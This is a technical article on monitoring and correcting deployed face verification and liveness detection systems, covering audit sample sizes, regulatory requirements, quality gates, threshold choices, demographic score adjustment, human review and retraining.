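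To check the method, one of the researchers spent 200 hours labelling the faces by hand. For all five services, the error curves from the automatic labels closely followed those from the hand labels. The researchers also found lower accuracy for Asian women.

The method needs several photos of each person, which a company that takes daily selfies of its couriers would have, but a bank with one selfie and one licence per customer wouldn't. The method also relies on the services it is testing. If all five services fail to match someone's profile photo to their other photos, the method may label it as a photo of a stranger and leave the error out of the results. Knott and colleagues kept only photos in which every service found exactly one face, so their figures exclude failures caused by a second face in the picture.

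Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for deciding where to look first. An operator that sees the estimated FNMR double on one phone should spend its limited review time on that phone, and check the estimate against confirmed answers before publishing a figure or changing the threshold.

### How many cases an audit needs

If the FMR is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no false match in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1 - 0.0001)^n$. This falls to 5% when

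$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

An audit that finds no false match in about 30,000 independent comparisons therefore supports an FMR below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. (The earlier figure of 43,800 was higher because that procedure sets thresholds for two classes at once.) By the same formula, finding no false match among the 3,000 stranger pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild supports only an FMR below about 1 in 1,000. *Position* (2026) reports its main results on that collection at a higher FMR of 1%.

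Detecting a change takes a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, an operator needs about this many labelled cases in each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

| Change to detect | Labelled cases in each period |
|---|---|
| FNMR from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 genuine attempts |
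| FNMR from 0.2% to 0.4% | About 11,700 genuine attempts |
| APCER from 5% to 10% | About 430 attacks |

These figures apply to each group separately, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% on any of 20 phone models takes about 46,000 labelled genuine attempts per period, before any allowance for false alarms. Few operators can confirm that many identities by hand. They can hire testers to stage 430 attack presentations, which measures how well the system stops the attacks those testers know about.

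### Pairs that share a person

The 30,000 comparisons have to be independent. Comparing every possible pair among 246 people gives 30,135 comparisons, but these are not independent because each person appears in 245 of them. If the sample happens to leave out the few people who resemble many others, the audit may find no false matches.

If one person in 200 falsely matches 1% of strangers and nobody else causes false matches, the overall FMR is about 1 in 10,000. An audit of 30,000 independent pairs would find no false match, and so give false reassurance, about 5% of the time. An audit of all the roughly 30,000 pairs among 246 people would do so about 32% of the time, usually because the sample didn't include anyone who causes false matches.

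Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, show where the extra uncertainty comes from. With $G$ people and $Y_{ij}$ as the rate at which images of persons $i$ and $j$ falsely match, the variance of the measured FMR is

$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{FMR}}) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\text{Var}(Y_{12}) + \frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\text{Cov}(Y_{12}, Y_{13})$$

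The first term is what an analyst would get by treating the pairs as independent, and it shrinks quickly because the number of pairs grows with the square of $G$. The second term arises because pairs that share a person are correlated. It shrinks only as $1/G$, so it dominates in large samples. In the example with one unusual face in 200, comparing all the pairs among 2,000 people gives about two million comparisons, equivalent to only about 97,000 independent ones.

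Fogliato and colleagues found that intervals that ignore this dependence are too narrow. In one simulation with 50 people and five images of each, such intervals would have led an analyst to conclude that one of two equally accurate algorithms was worse. A resampling method widely used in face recognition also underestimated the uncertainty of the FMR. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, with the number of pairs reduced to allow for the dependence.

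An audit that finds no false matches provides no data for estimating the dependence, so the formula uses half the number of people instead. For 246 people this is 123, and the upper limit for the FMR is about 3%, 300 times NIST's limit. That is very cautious, but it reflects how little evidence 246 people provide about rare faces.

In *Identities, Not Pairs*, Khazem (2026) tested the same problem on images of products, landmarks, birds, cars and other objects. A confidence bound that treated the pairs as independent should have failed in at most 5% of samples, but failed in up to 55%. The study didn't include faces, so the size of the problem may differ for them, but pairs of face images share identities in the same way.

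A large service can avoid most of the difficulty by using each customer in only one pair. Making 30,000 comparisons this way requires 60,000 people and leaves billions of possible pairs unused, but the simple formula then applies. An operator with fewer customers can use all its pairs with the adjusted interval, and report the number of people along with the number of comparisons.

### What the rules require after launch

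NIST's guidelines, which US federal agencies follow for their online services, require independent organisations to test the face matcher and the attack detection periodically, but don't set an interval. They recommend that providers also run their own tests, timed to the vendor's updates. Providers must publish the results, at least in summary, and monitor whether their fraud checks still work. For document checks, the guidelines only recommend independent tests, but providers must test the types of document their users present and publish the results.

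The guidelines also require that no demographic group have results more than 25% worse than the overall population, with the same threshold used for everyone. In NIST's example, if the overall FNMR is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. Telling those two rates apart with 80% power takes about 47,000 labelled genuine attempts for each rate. Many current algorithms appear unable to meet the limit for false matches, because NIST's tests often find FMRs that differ tenfold or more between groups. There is also no general agreement on how to measure fairness, as testing researcher Neily Sanon argues in a guest post described in Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*.

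ETSI's standard applies to identity checks for trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. It sets no fixed error limits, but each provider must state its own goals for false acceptances, false rejections, missed attacks (APCER) and genuine attempts flagged as attacks (BPCER). These goals must at least match industry best practice and be kept up to date as threats change. The provider must also test its systems regularly against updated reference data. Meeting the goals for false acceptances and missed attacks is required, but meeting those for rejecting genuine people is only recommended, so a provider could comply while turning away more genuine applicants than it aims to.

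An accredited laboratory must evaluate the provider's detection of presentation and injection attacks by the end of 2026, and again at least every second year. Biometric Update describes European providers as racing to meet that deadline. Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461* says that a successor standard was still in draft in July 2026. New phones and attack tools come out more often than every two years, so the regular tests against updated data matter more for detecting drift than the laboratory evaluations, if the provider updates the data.

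The EU AI Act lists remote biometric identification, which searches a database for a match, as a high-risk use, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after launch therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary selfie check under that category. But the Act also classes AI systems that make decisions about ending people's work contracts as high-risk, so a delivery platform in the EU that automatically removed couriers after failed selfies could have monitoring duties that a bank using the same software wouldn't have.

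## Corrections that leave the model unchanged

When errors rise in dim light or on one phone, an operator can try other corrections before retraining the network. The cheapest is usually to get a better picture. The operator can also adjust the match threshold, replace old reference images, or have a person review rejected applicants.

### Quality gates

A quality gate scores each photo before the face comparison and asks for another if the score is too low. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests how well such scores predict failed matches. NIST compares border photos with visa-style portraits, using a threshold that gives 15 accurate face matchers a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. It then discards the border photos with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the FNMR. A perfect gate would reduce the FNMR to zero by discarding 1% of the photos.

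Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports a false non-match rate of 0.30% after the company's algorithm discarded 5% of the photos in August 2025. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* confirms this was the best result in that category, but describes progress in the field as gradual.

The gate cuts false rejections by 70%, but most of the photos it discards were good enough to match. Without it, 100 of 10,000 genuine photos would have failed. The gate discards 500, and about 29 of the remaining 9,500 still fail. This means about 71 of the discarded photos would have failed and about 429 would have matched.

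Whether the gate helps depends on how many of the 500 people it rejects try again. If they all do, and their new photos are as good as the ones that passed, about 30 people fail in total. If they all give up, 529 fail. Once about one in seven of them gives up, more people fail with the gate than without it, assuming that people rejected by the matcher could not have tried again.

Quality gates also work less well on photos from the worst cameras. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, reports that quality algorithms do worse on kiosk photos than on ordinary border photos. An operator with many poor photos would therefore have to reject more of them to get the same benefit.

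### Rejections that disappear from the count

People who never get past the gate don't appear in the FNMR, which covers only completed comparisons. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, use a false rejection rate (FRR) that includes them:

$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + (1 - \text{FTA}) \times \text{FNMR}$$

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of pictures from which the software can't produce an embedding. For a live service, the operator should also count the people the quality gate permanently rejected.

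The difference can be large. Schulz and colleagues photographed volunteers at a German test centre with 13 cameras at once, then used a commercial algorithm to compare each frontal picture with the others taken at the same moment.

| Camera position | FTA | FNMR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° above the face | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45° above | 6.4% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 45° below | 11.6% | 6.3% | 17.1% |

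The FNMRs can be calculated from the published counts. With the camera 45° above the face, 7.3% of genuine attempts failed, but an operator who reported only the FNMR would appear to meet NIST's 1% limit or come very close.

### Guidance and light

In the same experiment, a camera 45° to the side caused an FRR of only 1.0% to 1.3%, so the height of the phone mattered much more than a sideways turn. This suggests telling applicants to hold the phone at eye level rather than leave it on a table and look down at it. The effect may be larger in practice, because these pictures were taken on the same day with the same light and expression, whereas a selfie and a licence portrait differ in all three.

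Quality software can supply such instructions if it measures each fault separately. In Yang's example, a head turned by 20 degrees produces the advice "Face forward", and other readings prompt the user to close their mouth or take off their glasses. Some faults need no instruction. For example, an app can turn a rotated document portrait upright before it reaches the matcher.

There is less evidence on light. Sirotin and Vemury recommend adjusting it but didn't measure how much that helps. A rough calculation shows how far an app could go by using the phone's screen as a lamp. A screen with brightness $L$ and area $A$, at distance $d$ from the face, gives about

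$$E = \frac{L A}{d^2}$$

A screen of 0.01 square metres at 500 candelas per square metre gives about 31 lux at a distance of 40 centimetres, which is somewhat brighter than the dim setting in the liveness experiment. That experiment tested nothing between dim and office light, so it is hard to say how many rejections the screen would prevent. An operator could easily test this by switching the screen light on for a random half of sessions and comparing completion rates.

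### Gates that treat skin as a fault

A photo-quality check that measures brightness on the face can score dark skin as if it were bad lighting. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested all the measures in the international face-quality standard on four photo collections. Most showed no clear difference by age, gender or skin tone, and neither did the overall quality score. But the measures of average brightness and dynamic range gave lower scores to darker skin. An operator would therefore do better to use the overall score than to set a minimum for either of those measures.

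According to Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system still favors white males*, the BBC submitted more than 1,000 photos of politicians to the UK passport website's automatic photo checker in 2020. The checker rated the photos as poor for 22% of darker-skinned women, 15% of darker-skinned men, 14% of lighter-skinned women and 9% of lighter-skinned men. It also flagged one woman's mouth as open when it was clearly closed. Some of the photos may have broken the passport rules, but that would explain the gap only if photos of darker-skinned people broke them more often.

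BBC News' *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* says that the Home Office knew of the problem when it launched the service, and that users can override the check. An override is a sensible safeguard for any photo-quality check. If the app lets people submit the picture anyway after two refusals, a biased check delays them but doesn't shut them out. The exception is a picture too poor to compare safely, such as one with a tiny face, because it could match a stranger.

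*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye instead of the skin. It reports that this predicts recognition failures about as well as measuring skin does, without depending on skin tone. The white of the eye is a very small part of a selfie, however, and glasses or narrowed eyes may hide it.

### Moving the threshold

If better pictures aren't possible, the operator can accept lower scores. For the poor-light example from the score model, the table shows how much false matches increase when the operator accepts scores low enough to bring the FNMR back to its old 0.05%.

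| Threshold | FNMR in poor light | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 1.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3.67 | 1.0% | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 3.22 | 0.27% | 6.4 in 10,000 |
| 2.72 | 0.05% | 33 in 10,000 |

Fully restoring the old false non-match rate (FNMR) makes false matches 33 times as common. Reducing the FNMR only to NIST's 1% limit increases false matches much less, but still puts them slightly over their own limit.

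Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much fraud there is. Suppose a million genuine people apply, one in ten of them in poor light, along with 1,000 impostors who use strangers' documents at random. Lowering the threshold from 3.72 to 2.72 cuts wrongful rejections from about 1,600 to 60 and raises the expected number of accepted impostors from 0.1 to 3.3. The two thresholds are about equally good for a service that considers accepting one impostor as bad as rejecting 480 genuine people. The lower threshold is less worthwhile if impostors choose documents from people who look like them, and more impostors may apply once they learn that the check is easier to pass. Providers bound by NIST's rules can't choose to lower the threshold this way.

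It is tempting to use the lower threshold only for pictures taken in poor light. Unfortunately, a fraudster can turn off the lamp.

Setting a separate threshold for each phone model has the same weakness if the phone lowers only the same-person scores. It makes more sense when a phone or a software update shifts all the scores, because the new threshold then restores the old false match rate. The operator can set that threshold using only its own comparisons between strangers. These are a better guide than the vendor's recommended threshold, since such recommendations were often wrong in the 2024 Homeland Security trial.

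### Loosening liveness detection

The trade-off is worse for presentation attack detection (PAD), because its two error rates start much higher. Suppose a detector scores how genuine each attempt looks, and attacks have a mean score of 0 and real users a mean of 3.53, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.645, the detector misses 5% of attacks and rejects 3% of real users. If dim light lowers the real users' mean by 1, it rejects 19% of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 brings that rate back to 3%, but the detector then misses 26% of attacks.

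Howard and colleagues warn that operators may feel pressure to loosen the setting in this way. Nearly all sessions are genuine, so complaints about rejections reach the operator long before reports of successful attacks do.

Even good products have to trade off stopping attacks against accepting genuine users. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy's system stopped every attack in the second Homeland Security trial but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. A slightly looser setting might have met both limits, but testers would have to run the attacks again to find out.

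The operator can also use separate settings for each phone model here. Biometric Update reports that error rates in the 2024 trial varied significantly between phones, both for attacks and for genuine users. But the operator would need to stage attacks on every model that gets its own settings, which soon becomes expensive.

### Adjusting scores by demographic group

At a single threshold, some populations have far more false matches than others. Score normalisation tries to correct this by rescaling the scores of each group. Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, tested nine versions. In one of the simplest, the developer takes a separate collection of labelled photos, compares different people within each group $d$, and records the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of their scores. The adjusted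 score for a new pair is

$$s' = \frac{s - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

The system then uses one threshold for $s'$. This is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold for the original score.

Subtracting a fixed amount from a population's scores can equalise false matches but widen the gap in false rejections. In the score model, if a population's different-person scores are 0.5 higher than average, subtracting 0.5 from all its scores lowers its FMR from 6.4 to 1 in 10,000. If its same-person scores are also 0.5 higher, its FNMR returns to everyone else's 0.05%. If its same-person scores are average, its FNMR rises from 0.05% to 0.27%.

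Linghu and colleagues therefore used a measure that includes both errors:

$$W = \sqrt{\frac{\max_d \text{FMR}_d}{\text{GM}(\text{FMR})} \times \frac{\max_d \text{FNMR}_d}{\text{GM}(\text{FNMR})}}$$

GM is the geometric mean over the groups, and $W = 1$ means all groups have the same error rates. The table shows $W$ before and after this adjustment on a public collection of celebrity photos, at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000.

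| Network | Two genders | Four ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, smaller | 1.65 → 1.18 | 3.81 → 2.52 |
| ArcFace, larger | 1.40 → 1.13 | 4.01 → 2.65 |
| AdaFace | 1.29 → 1.04 | 1.93 → 1.66 |
| MagFace | 1.20 → 1.04 | 1.84 → 1.86 |
| DALIFace | 1.39 → 1.05 | 2.35 → 2.46 |

The adjustment nearly removed the gender differences. For ethnicity, it helped the weaker networks most but made two of the three best ones slightly worse. Linghu and colleagues conclude that all their techniques improve fairness at low FMRs and that none reduces accuracy, but their tables include exceptions to both claims. On another collection, one technique raised AdaFace's $W$ from 3.46 to 7.06. With another technique, the larger ArcFace network accepted 86.8% of genuine pairs, down from 89.7%. The test also used an FMR ten times NIST's limit. Closer to that limit, the result depends more on extreme scores, which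 a mean and standard deviation describe badly.

### Objections to separate thresholds

The argument for group adjustment is that a single threshold already treats people unequally. A Ghanaian man whose passport is stolen has less protection than a Polish man in the same situation, and the operator can change that without modifying the network. The objections are mostly practical but serious.

The system needs each person's demographic group, which Linghu and colleagues assume the operator learns at enrolment. But identity documents rarely state ethnicity, and software that guesses it from a face will be wrong for some people, particularly those of mixed ancestry. *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) avoids labels by sorting embeddings into clusters of similar faces and calculating a threshold for each cluster. But in Linghu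 and colleagues' tests, this method increased $W$ for every network on both versions of one of their two collections.

Rules may also forbid using different thresholds for different groups. NIST requires the same threshold for everyone, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. A bank would also struggle to explain to a rejected customer that he would have passed if the software had put him in another group.

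If thresholds differ by group and applicants state their own ethnicity, an impostor can pick the answer that gives the lowest threshold. Taking the group from the reference image removes that option. But fraudsters may still target the easier group if the operator sets thresholds to equalise false rejections, because a group with worse photos then gets a lower threshold, which makes its members' documents more useful to a thief.

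A single stricter threshold avoids most of these problems. In the score model, raising it from 3.72 to 4.22 gives the population with higher different-person scores an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The FNMR for everyone else rises to 0.27%, well within NIST's limit. With a good matcher and decent pictures, this is probably the better choice. It works less well when pictures are poor, since it would reject nearly 4% of genuine people in the bad light of the earlier example.

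### Updating the reference image

People look less like their reference photos as they age, and none of these changes corrects for that. A service that checks the same people repeatedly can use template update, which replaces or adds stored embeddings after successful checks so that the reference follows the changing face. This works for a company that checks its couriers every day, but not for a bank that checks a customer once against a nine-year-old licence photo.

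Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, tested reference updates on 46 people who had posted daily photos of themselves on YouTube, some for up to twelve years. Each person started with five stored photos. The researchers divided the later photos into nine batches in chronological order, updated the references with one batch and measured the errors on the next. The table gives average equal error rates for two versions of FaceNet, an older face network.

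| Method | Better version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2.54% | 15.78% |
| Add every photo the system accepts | 2.70% | 16.58% |
| Keep the five most typical accepted photos | 0.62% | 8.94% |

The selective method averages a person's accepted embeddings and keeps the five closest to that average. It cut errors by three-quarters in the better of the two versions. Adding every accepted photo made both versions slightly worse, probably because some of those photos showed other people. A wrong acceptance normally affects only one check, but if the system stores the impostor's photo, it can corrupt the reference for later checks too. The share of stored photos that showed impostors grew with each update.

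A cautious operator would require a higher score for an update than for a login, and would keep comparing new photos with the original document portrait. Orrù and colleagues accepted photos for updating at a false acceptance rate of 1%, a hundred times NIST's limit for the false match rate. But with a stricter threshold, the system updates only from photos that already match well, so the people whose faces have changed most will benefit least.

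Newer algorithms may need fewer updates. Schulz and colleagues followed volunteers for more than two and a half years and found that scores from one commercial algorithm averaged 0.009 below the starting point in the first year and 0.016 below it in the third. Much of the first drop was not due to ageing, because the starting score came from comparing a photo with itself. The average same-person score was about 0.99 and the threshold was 0.755, so the further fall of 0.006 over two years would still leave a typical score far above the threshold. Scores from the open-source algorithms fell faster.

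Schulz and colleagues still recommend periodic re-enrolment, in which people return for a new reference photo. Their results only weakly support doing this often for adults when the algorithm is good. But their volunteers were mostly young adults photographed in studio light, and NIST's results are much worse for people first photographed in their early teens. An operator could sensibly ask a 23-year-old for a newer photo but not a 50-year-old.

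### Sending the case to a person

Some genuine users will fail verification whatever the operator adjusts. Trained staff can resolve many problems with pictures and documents, but they are much less reliable when the only question is whether two faces belong to the same person.

The University of Aberdeen's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks* describes a test in which Australian passport officers decided whether the person in front of them was the one in the photo. They were wrong 15% of the time, no better than ordinary people.

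An error rate like that matters most for impostors. Suppose a share $r$ of the impostors whom the software rejects ask for a review, and staff wrongly accept a share $h$ of those. An impostor's overall chance of passing the face comparison is then

$$\text{FMR} + (1 - \text{FMR})\, r\, h$$

With an FMR of 1 in 10,000, $r = 1$ and $h = 0.15$, an impostor's chance of passing is about 15%, so a human reviewer would make an impostor about 1,500 times more likely to pass. The 15% may not apply to impostors alone, but even $h = 0.01$ would raise the chance to about 1 in 100. Staff who overrule a face matcher therefore need evidence other than their own impression of the two photos.

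That evidence could be a second document, a letter sent to a known address or a visit to a branch. An operator could also read a passport's chip, which gives the matcher the original digital portrait instead of a photo of a printed one. Each option excludes some people, such as those without a passport, a fixed address or a nearby branch, so the operator needs to offer more than one.

Staff time is the main expense. If a service rejects 14.6% of 100,000 genuine applicants, as Wombat did in the GSA study, and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 2,400 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. Halving the rejections with a better camera screen would save about 1,200 of those hours.

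## Retraining and replacing the model

The developer has to retrain or replace the network if fraudsters start to use a mask unlike anything in the liveness detector's training data, or if a new phone camera makes the scores of genuine applicants and strangers overlap. Better pictures and a different threshold don't help much in these cases. Retraining and replacement are both expensive, and the new network may make errors that the old one didn't.

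### Where new training images come from

The most relevant images come from the operator's own applicants, because they reflect the phones, cards and rooms the model has to handle. Incode's *Facial Recognition* (2024), a vendor's account of its own product, describes a training set of about 41 million selfies and document photos from live checks, showing about 4.6 million people. Another passage gives 4,600 people, presumably a misprint, since that would mean nearly 9,000 photos of each. The images come from clients who signed an "ML Consent". It isn't clear whether these clients are the applicants or the companies that buy the software. If they are the companies, their signatures wouldn't show that the applicants had agreed.

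Incode labels the training images partly with software that groups photos of the same person. If such software can't match an applicant's selfie to her licence, it may label the two photos as different people, and the new network will learn the same mistake. Liveness detectors have a similar problem, because a developer who labels every accepted session as genuine also mislabels the attacks the detector missed.

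A developer can also buy or download a collection of face photos. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 well-known collections of real faces, ten of which are no longer available from their creators. Researchers took many of these photos from the web without asking the people in them. Copies still circulate, so a developer needs evidence of consent as well as a licence for commercial use, because even a permissive licence may show only that the photographer agreed.

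Augmentation creates more training images by altering ones the developer already has. Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, mirrored half of their training photos at random, changed properties such as brightness and sharpness, and covered random rectangles. The labels remain correct because a mirrored photo still shows the same person. But the changes have to suit the task. Mirroring a licence produces reversed text, which no genuine card has, and heavy smoothing can remove the printed dots that a liveness detector needs to find.

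### Synthetic faces compared with real ones

Vidal and colleagues also trained the same type of network on several real and synthetic collections and tested each version on real photos. The last column shows the share of genuine comparisons that each version would reject at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a difficult public collection.

| Training data | Average accuracy on five easier sets | Genuine comparisons rejected on IJB-C |
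|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.3% | 3.3% |
| Arc2Face (synthetic) | 96.0% | 7.3% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 94.7% | 13.3% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 92.7% | 43.8% |
| DigiFace (synthetic) | 79.4% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on DCFace and Vec2Face have about the same average accuracy, but at the strict threshold the one trained on Vec2Face rejects more than twice as many genuine people. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes synthetic-only training as slightly behind real data in certain scenarios. That description fits the averages better than the results in the last column.

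Arc2Face did best among the synthetic collections, but its makers trained the generator on about 42 million real photos from the web, so it doesn't avoid the consent problem. The Vec2Face paper reported better results than CASIA-WebFace on IJB-C, but Vidal and colleagues found Vec2Face far behind. The training procedure evidently matters a lot, so a developer can't rely on the figures that come with a synthetic collection.

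Borsukiewicz and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that the best synthetic collection, VariFace, reaches 95.7% average accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the real photos in CASIA-WebFace. However, VariFace needed six million images to do this. With half a million, about the size of CASIA-WebFace, it reaches 94.1%. In the first of two competitions they describe, the best results came from mixing synthetic and real photos. In the second, some teams did better with synthetic data than with real.

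Synthetic faces could fill gaps in a developer's data, but image generators can't reliably produce every kind of face. In *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks*, Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2025) found that a generator often didn't follow requests for faces with albinism, Down syndrome, vitiligo or tooth braces. Developers are likely to have few real photos of people with the first three conditions, so the generator often fails where they most need synthetic images.

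Synthetic faces may also be useful for testing. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo, 2026) compared 12 synthetic collections with seven real test sets, using 24 models. The two best synthetic collections agreed with the real sets about as well as the real sets agreed with each other. That is good enough for comparing models, but an operator also needs to know how many of its own applicants a model will reject, and a ranking doesn't show that.

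A detector trained on synthetic identity cards may also learn the flaws of one generator and miss forgeries made by others. Grother warns of a similar problem with detectors that examine a single photo for morphing, which can work well on the generator they were trained on but not on new morphing methods. Learning one generator's flaws could help explain why the best public models that Das and colleagues tested missed over a quarter of unfamiliar synthetic cards. A developer can check for this by leaving one generator out of training and testing the detector on its output.

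### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers usually train a face network to sort photos by person. Each person $j$ in the training data has a reference direction, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between that direction and the embedding of photo $i$. ArcFace, a widely used method, minimises

$$L_{\text{ID}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{k\cos(\theta_{iy_i}+m)}}{e^{k\cos(\theta_{iy_i}+m)} + \sum_{j \neq y_i} e^{k\cos\theta_{ij}}}$$

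Here $N$ is the number of photos, $y_i$ is the person in photo $i$, $k$ is a scaling constant and $m$ is a margin, often 0.5 radians. The loss is small when each embedding is still much closer to the right person's direction than to anyone else's after the margin is added. After training, the developer discards the directions and keeps the network.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model's existing weights on new images. This needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. But if the loss is calculated only on new images, it does not penalise errors on the old ones. A liveness detector fine-tuned only on silicone masks may therefore get worse at detecting photos on screens. Researchers call a large decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

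Detectors for deepfakes, which are digitally manipulated faces, give some idea of how much a model can forget when it is retrained. *Unifying Locality of KANs and Feature Drift Compensation Projection* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained detectors on one data set after another. Forgetting usually means the average fall in accuracy on earlier data sets. Forgetting was 11.42% for a method called CoReD and 7.01% for one called DFIL, although both reused some old data. If a liveness detector that caught 95% of printed photos lost 11.42 percentage points, it would miss about 16% of them instead of 5%.

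In another experiment, the researchers' own method stored no old images and ended with 2.60% forgetting. Its area under the curve was 94.40%, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine face. The second figure is needed because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. Deepfakes differ from masks and prints, so an operator would have to test its own detector on both old and new attacks.

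### Replay and distillation

Replay mixes some of the old images into the new training data. It is simple, but *Face-D(^2)CL* (2026) notes that it takes memory and raises privacy concerns. *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that privacy rules typically prohibit reusing old face images without strict safeguards and explicit consent. An operator can more easily keep images of attacks staged by paid testers, who can consent in advance. It can also store a small set of condensed artificial images instead. *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026) reports that its version of this approach reduced the risk of revealing identities on the measures it used.

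Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the old network, the teacher, and penalises the new network for departing from its output. Hasan, Sami and Nasrabadi (2024), in *CLFace*, describe the usual loss as a weighted sum of an identity term and a distillation term. With one of their own distillation terms, it becomes

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{ID}} + \lambda_2 \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \cos\!\left(f_i^{\text{old}}, f_i^{\text{new}}\right)\right]$$

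where $f_i^{\text{old}}$ and $f_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two networks' embeddings of photo $i$. To combine this with replay, the developer includes old photos among the $N$.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between learning and remembering. Suppose a network has a single parameter, whose best value is 0 for the old data and 1 for the new, and each loss grows with the square of the distance from its best value. The combined loss is lowest at $\lambda_1 / (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$. With equal weights, the parameter moves halfway to the new optimum. If the distillation term counts nine times as much, it moves only a tenth of the way.

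Distillation also preserves the old network's mistakes. If the old network produces poor embeddings for a new phone's selfies, the new network shouldn't copy them. It makes more sense to apply the distillation term to the kinds of photos the old network handled well, and to use confirmed labels to train the new network on the new phone's selfies.

Hasan and colleagues drop the identity term after the first round of training because it requires a direction for every person. With 4.6 million people and embeddings of 512 numbers, the directions alone would take about 2.4 billion numbers. They report that their method did better than earlier ones on people who weren't in the training data.

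### Adapting liveness detection

Domain generalisation is meant to prepare a detector for conditions the developer has no data on. The developer trains the network on several collections of images, favouring cues that work in all of them. One method adds a second classifier, which is trained to identify an image's collection from the network's features, and penalises the network when this classifier is correct. Li and colleagues point out that these methods may still fail when the new conditions are very different from those in the training data.

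Large pretrained networks offer a broader starting point, but they did badly on unfamiliar datasets when Lorenz and colleagues trained only a small final layer. Li and colleagues argue that a frozen network can't learn the subtle traces of new attacks, and that unrestricted fine-tuning destroys its general knowledge.

Their compromise uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and text. For each new setting, they train a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, and limit how much the weights that mattered most in earlier settings can change. The system processes each new image with the prompts from the most similar known setting. They report less forgetting and better results in unfamiliar settings. The method could still fail on a new phone if its pictures resemble the wrong setting.

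Test-time adaptation adjusts the detector during use, without labels. A simple version shifts recent scores so that their average returns to its usual level. This relies on nearly all sessions being genuine. In the earlier liveness example, genuine users had a mean score of 3.53, attacks had a mean of 0 and the threshold was 1.645, so the detector missed 5% of attacks. If dim light lowers all the scores by the same amount, the adjustment corrects them exactly.

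Suppose instead that fraudsters flood the service, raising attacks to 20% of sessions. The average score falls to 2.82, so the system adds 0.71 to every score. The detector then misses about 17% of attacks, more than three times the previous share. Fraudsters could cause this on purpose by submitting many bad prints and then using their best mask. Published measurements of test-time adaptation in live identity checks appear to be lacking, so using it to raise an alarm would be safer than letting it change decisions.

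### Stored embeddings from the old network

When a face network is replaced, the new network's embeddings may not be comparable with the stored ones, a problem that other classifiers don't have. Suppose the old network gives Maria Lopez the embedding $(1, 0)$ and her cousin $(0, 1)$. The new one separates them equally well but gives Maria $(0, 1)$ and her cousin $(-1, 0)$. Maria's new selfie then has a similarity of 0 to her own stored embedding and 1 to her cousin's. With 512 numbers per embedding instead of two, such an accidental match is unlikely. If the two networks' directions are unrelated, nearly all similarities between new and stored embeddings will be close to 0, and the system will reject almost everyone.

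The problem affects services that store embeddings, such as a delivery company that checks its couriers every day. A bank that compares a selfie with a licence photo only once avoids it, because the same network processes both photos.

If the company has kept the original photos, it can run them all through the new network. Search engineers call this backfilling, and *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes it as slow and computationally intensive. For a verification service, the amount of computation may be modest. One processor taking 20 milliseconds per photo would process ten million photos in about 56 hours. Deciding whether to keep the photos at all is harder, since a leak of face photos would probably do more harm than a leak of embeddings.

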